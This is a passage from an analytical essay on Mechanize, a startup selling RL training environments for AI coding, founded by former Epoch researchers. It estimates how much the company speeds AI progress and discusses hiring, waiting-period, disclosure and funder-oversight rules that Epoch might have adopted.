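Creating FrontierMath was also useful experience for building RL environments. Epoch had to find experts, pay them to write tasks that the best models couldn't do, and make the answers easy to grade. In FrontierMath, a model submits a short program and the grader checks the program's output. Mechanize does similar work, but asks engineers to write tasks about software.

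The founders also had useful contacts. Friedman paid for the FrontierMath pilot and then invested in Mechanize, although he invests in many AI companies and might have met the founders anyway. Working at Epoch gave them a reputation for understanding AI trends, which helps explain how three researchers could attract well-known investors to a company with no product.

The effect on AI progress is harder to judge, because it depends on what would have happened without Mechanize. Other companies were already building environments. AI News' *Silicon Valley bets big on environments to train AI agents* (2025) quotes Jennifer Li, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, as saying that all the big AI companies were making their own and also looking for outside suppliers. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, one reason to buy them is that copying websites and other software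 takes a lot of routine engineering, which an AI company may not want its own staff to do.

Mechanize had at least three serious rivals:

| Supplier | What it builds | Evidence of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | Copies of popular programs such as Excel and Salesforce | Annualised revenue grew from $1 million to more than $60 million within about a year; in talks at a valuation of about $750 million |
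| Deeptune | Copies of hundreds of business applications | Raised $43 million in March 2026; Mercor bought it in July |
| Bespoke Labs | Simulated companies with code, support tickets and email | Raised $40 million by July 2026, partly from people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta |

If Mechanize hadn't existed, Fleet, Deeptune and Bespoke Labs could have hired some of its engineers and sold more environments themselves. Deeptune was already supplying leading AI developers when Mercor, which pays experts to create training data, bought it (Riley). The details about Fleet come from The Information, and *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes Bespoke Labs.

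Other companies might not have matched all of Mechanize's work. Fleet and Deeptune mainly copy office software, while Mechanize specialises in difficult coding tasks. Bespoke Labs comes closer, because its simulated companies include large codebases. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* reported that one Mechanize engineer spends about a week on each task, mostly on making the grader fair and hard to cheat. An engineer who is good at this may be hard to replace quickly.

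Google's interest is the best evidence that Mechanize wasn't fully replaceable. Google was reportedly discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, although it could have bought tasks from other suppliers for much less. But that figure would include salaries and licence fees. It also reflects how much Google wanted to catch up with its competitors, which isn't the same as how much Mechanize could advance AI as a whole. The industry spends about $1.5 billion on AI infrastructure every 13 hours.

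### How many days Mechanize could add

A simple estimate of Mechanize's counterfactual effect as a supplier needs three assumptions:

days gained per year = 365 × share of progress in AI coding that comes from new environments × Mechanize's share of those environments × part that rivals wouldn't have supplied

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress that comes from new environments | 10% | 30% | 50% |
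| Mechanize's share of environments | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Part that rivals wouldn't have supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Gain for each year of work | About 1 hour | 1 day | 9 days |

In the middle case, about 0.27 percent of a year's progress depends on Mechanize. Without the company, AI coding would reach the same level about a day later.

Mechanize's share of the market is a guess based on its valuation. Fleet's reported valuation was about 12 times its annualised revenue. At the same ratio, Mechanize's $500 million valuation would imply revenue of about $40 million a year, or 3 percent of a $1.3 billion market.

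The size of the market is also uncertain. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic alone had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic spends only tens of millions a year on suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. Wing VC has a stake in this market through its investment in Bespoke Labs, but that would more likely lead it to overstate the spending. If the market were $400 million, Mechanize's share would be 10 percent.

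Mechanize's output looks small next to its founders' plan for a "GPT-3 moment", which would take about 550,000 tasks even if each represented a month of human work. If 25 of its 35 employees each finished a task a week for 48 weeks, they would make 1,200 tasks a year. At that rate the plan would take more than 450 years, so it depends on faster ways of making tasks or on many other suppliers.

The Google deal could add to the effect. Suppose it lets Google improve its coding models 30 days sooner. Google was behind OpenAI and Anthropic, so this would advance the best AI coding only if competition made those two companies work faster too. If competition brought their progress forward by a tenth as much, or three days, the total effect would be about four days.

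The real figure could be higher if other companies copied Mechanize's methods. The founders published their idea of training models to rebuild existing software, and a larger company could use it at a much greater scale. The figure could also be lower, because many of Mechanize's engineers would probably have worked on AI somewhere else. Only part of the effect is due to Epoch, since the founders might have started an AI company without working there.

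Better AI coding could speed up AI research, which might then improve coding further. On the EA Forum, Barnett argued that a runaway process of this kind was unlikely. Even if he is wrong, starting the process a day earlier would bring its later stages forward by only about a day.

A few days may still matter to people on both sides. About 160,000 people die every day, so someone who expects AI to deliver the cures the founders hope for would highly value getting them even one day sooner. People who expect a dangerous system would want the extra day to prepare. But the estimate barely supports the idea that founding Mechanize was the best way to help the world. In a discussion under Leong's posts, Ryan Greenblatt doubted that it was, even for someone who shared the founders' views.

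### Hiring people with the same values

After the launch, Leong argued that forecasting organisations should be more careful about whom they hire. Another commenter thought they should consider candidates' character as well as their opinions, since someone strongly attracted to money may be more likely to leave for a company.

A strict test of opinions might have kept Barnett out of Epoch, because he publicly opposed slowing AI down. It wouldn't have kept out Besiroglu, who helped found the institute. It also couldn't have accounted for later changes in people's views. Sevilla, for example, became more sceptical of AI risk after starting Epoch.

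Yarrow Bouchard, another forum user, argued that if Epoch hired only people who expected powerful AI soon and thought it very dangerous, its forecasts would tend to repeat those beliefs. Epoch would probably have missed Erdil's arguments for longer timelines, for instance. David Mathers replied that Epoch wouldn't have to hire so narrowly, because a person can expect powerful AI to take decades, or think the chance of catastrophe is low, and still not want to speed up AI progress.

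That would leave a wider range of candidates, but it would still exclude people who think faster AI is good, and those people may notice mistakes that others miss. Epoch didn't adopt this remedy. Two months after the launch, Sevilla wrote that he was glad to employ people with different beliefs as long as their work fitted Epoch's mission.

### Conditions on leaving

Epoch could have asked its researchers to wait a year before starting a company that sells to AI developers. If the founders had kept to such an agreement, Mechanize would have launched in April 2026, a month after Deeptune raised $43 million. Mechanize would have been a few months old when Google looked for help with coding, so the deal might never have happened.

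Such a promise could be hard to enforce. Mechanize is based in San Francisco, and California law voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor after they leave. Epoch could instead pay people to wait. One commenter quoted a salary of $200,000 for the head of the FrontierMath project. At that rate, paying three people for a year would cost $600,000. That is 12 percent of what Epoch spent in 2025, and quite a lot for a delay of perhaps a few days in AI coding.

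A waiting period doesn't punish anyone for their opinions, but it could discourage economists and engineers who want to work in industry later. Epoch would also have to decide which companies the waiting period covered. A ban on starting any AI organisation would have stopped Hobbhahn from founding Apollo Research, while a ban only on companies that speed up AI would force Epoch to take a side.

Epoch doesn't seem to have introduced a waiting period. Sevilla wrote that Epoch might negotiate a deal "at a fair price" if staff wanted to make money from work they had done there. Such a deal could cover a private dataset or benchmark, but not the skills and contacts that were probably worth more to Mechanize.

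### Conflict-of-interest rules

Stronger disclosure rules would have prevented most of the FrontierMath affair. If Epoch had refused to hide a sponsor from the mathematicians who contributed, they could have decided whether to help OpenAI. But Epoch might have lost the contract, and the public might have waited longer for a good mathematics benchmark.

One LessWrong commenter suggested that outsiders could make secrecy easier to detect by regularly asking Epoch whether it had an undisclosed funder. Epoch would answer "yes", "no" or "can't reply". If it couldn't reply, people would at least know that a contract might be preventing it from disclosing a funder.

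Epoch adopted disclosure rules for sponsors but doesn't seem to have published similar rules for employees who plan to start a company. It could require them to tell the director when they begin talks with investors, and to stop working on closely related projects. These rules wouldn't have prevented the founding of Mechanize, but they would have settled many of the later questions about what the founders were doing while still at Epoch. They would also do little to discourage honest disagreement, because employees would have to disclose only their business plans, not their opinions about AI.

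Epoch announced the first of its FrontierMath rules three months before Mechanize launched, too late to test whether the rules would have changed the founders' behaviour.

### Closer checks by funders

Some forum users thought funders should assess the whole organisation as well as the project it proposes. A funder that asked to see Epoch's contracts with AI companies might have found the secrecy clause before the mathematicians started work. It isn't clear whether Open Philanthropy knew about the clause.

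Vetting staff would have been less useful for preventing Mechanize, since even a funder who knew the founders' opinions in 2023 couldn't have foreseen the company. Shorter grants would let a funder react sooner, but they would make it harder for Epoch to plan. If researchers thought their funding depended on holding the right opinions, they might keep quiet about evidence that contradicted those opinions.

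Funders could avoid much of this problem by setting conditions on projects instead of beliefs. For example, a grant could require Epoch to own any benchmark it builds and to publish the terms on which AI companies can use it. Epoch has since adopted similar rules.

Epoch's main funder, Open Philanthropy, doesn't seem to have announced any new conditions. Two months after Epoch apologised, it gave Epoch a small grant to improve FrontierMath. The largest grant, in October 2026, was for general support, so Epoch can spend it much as it chooses.
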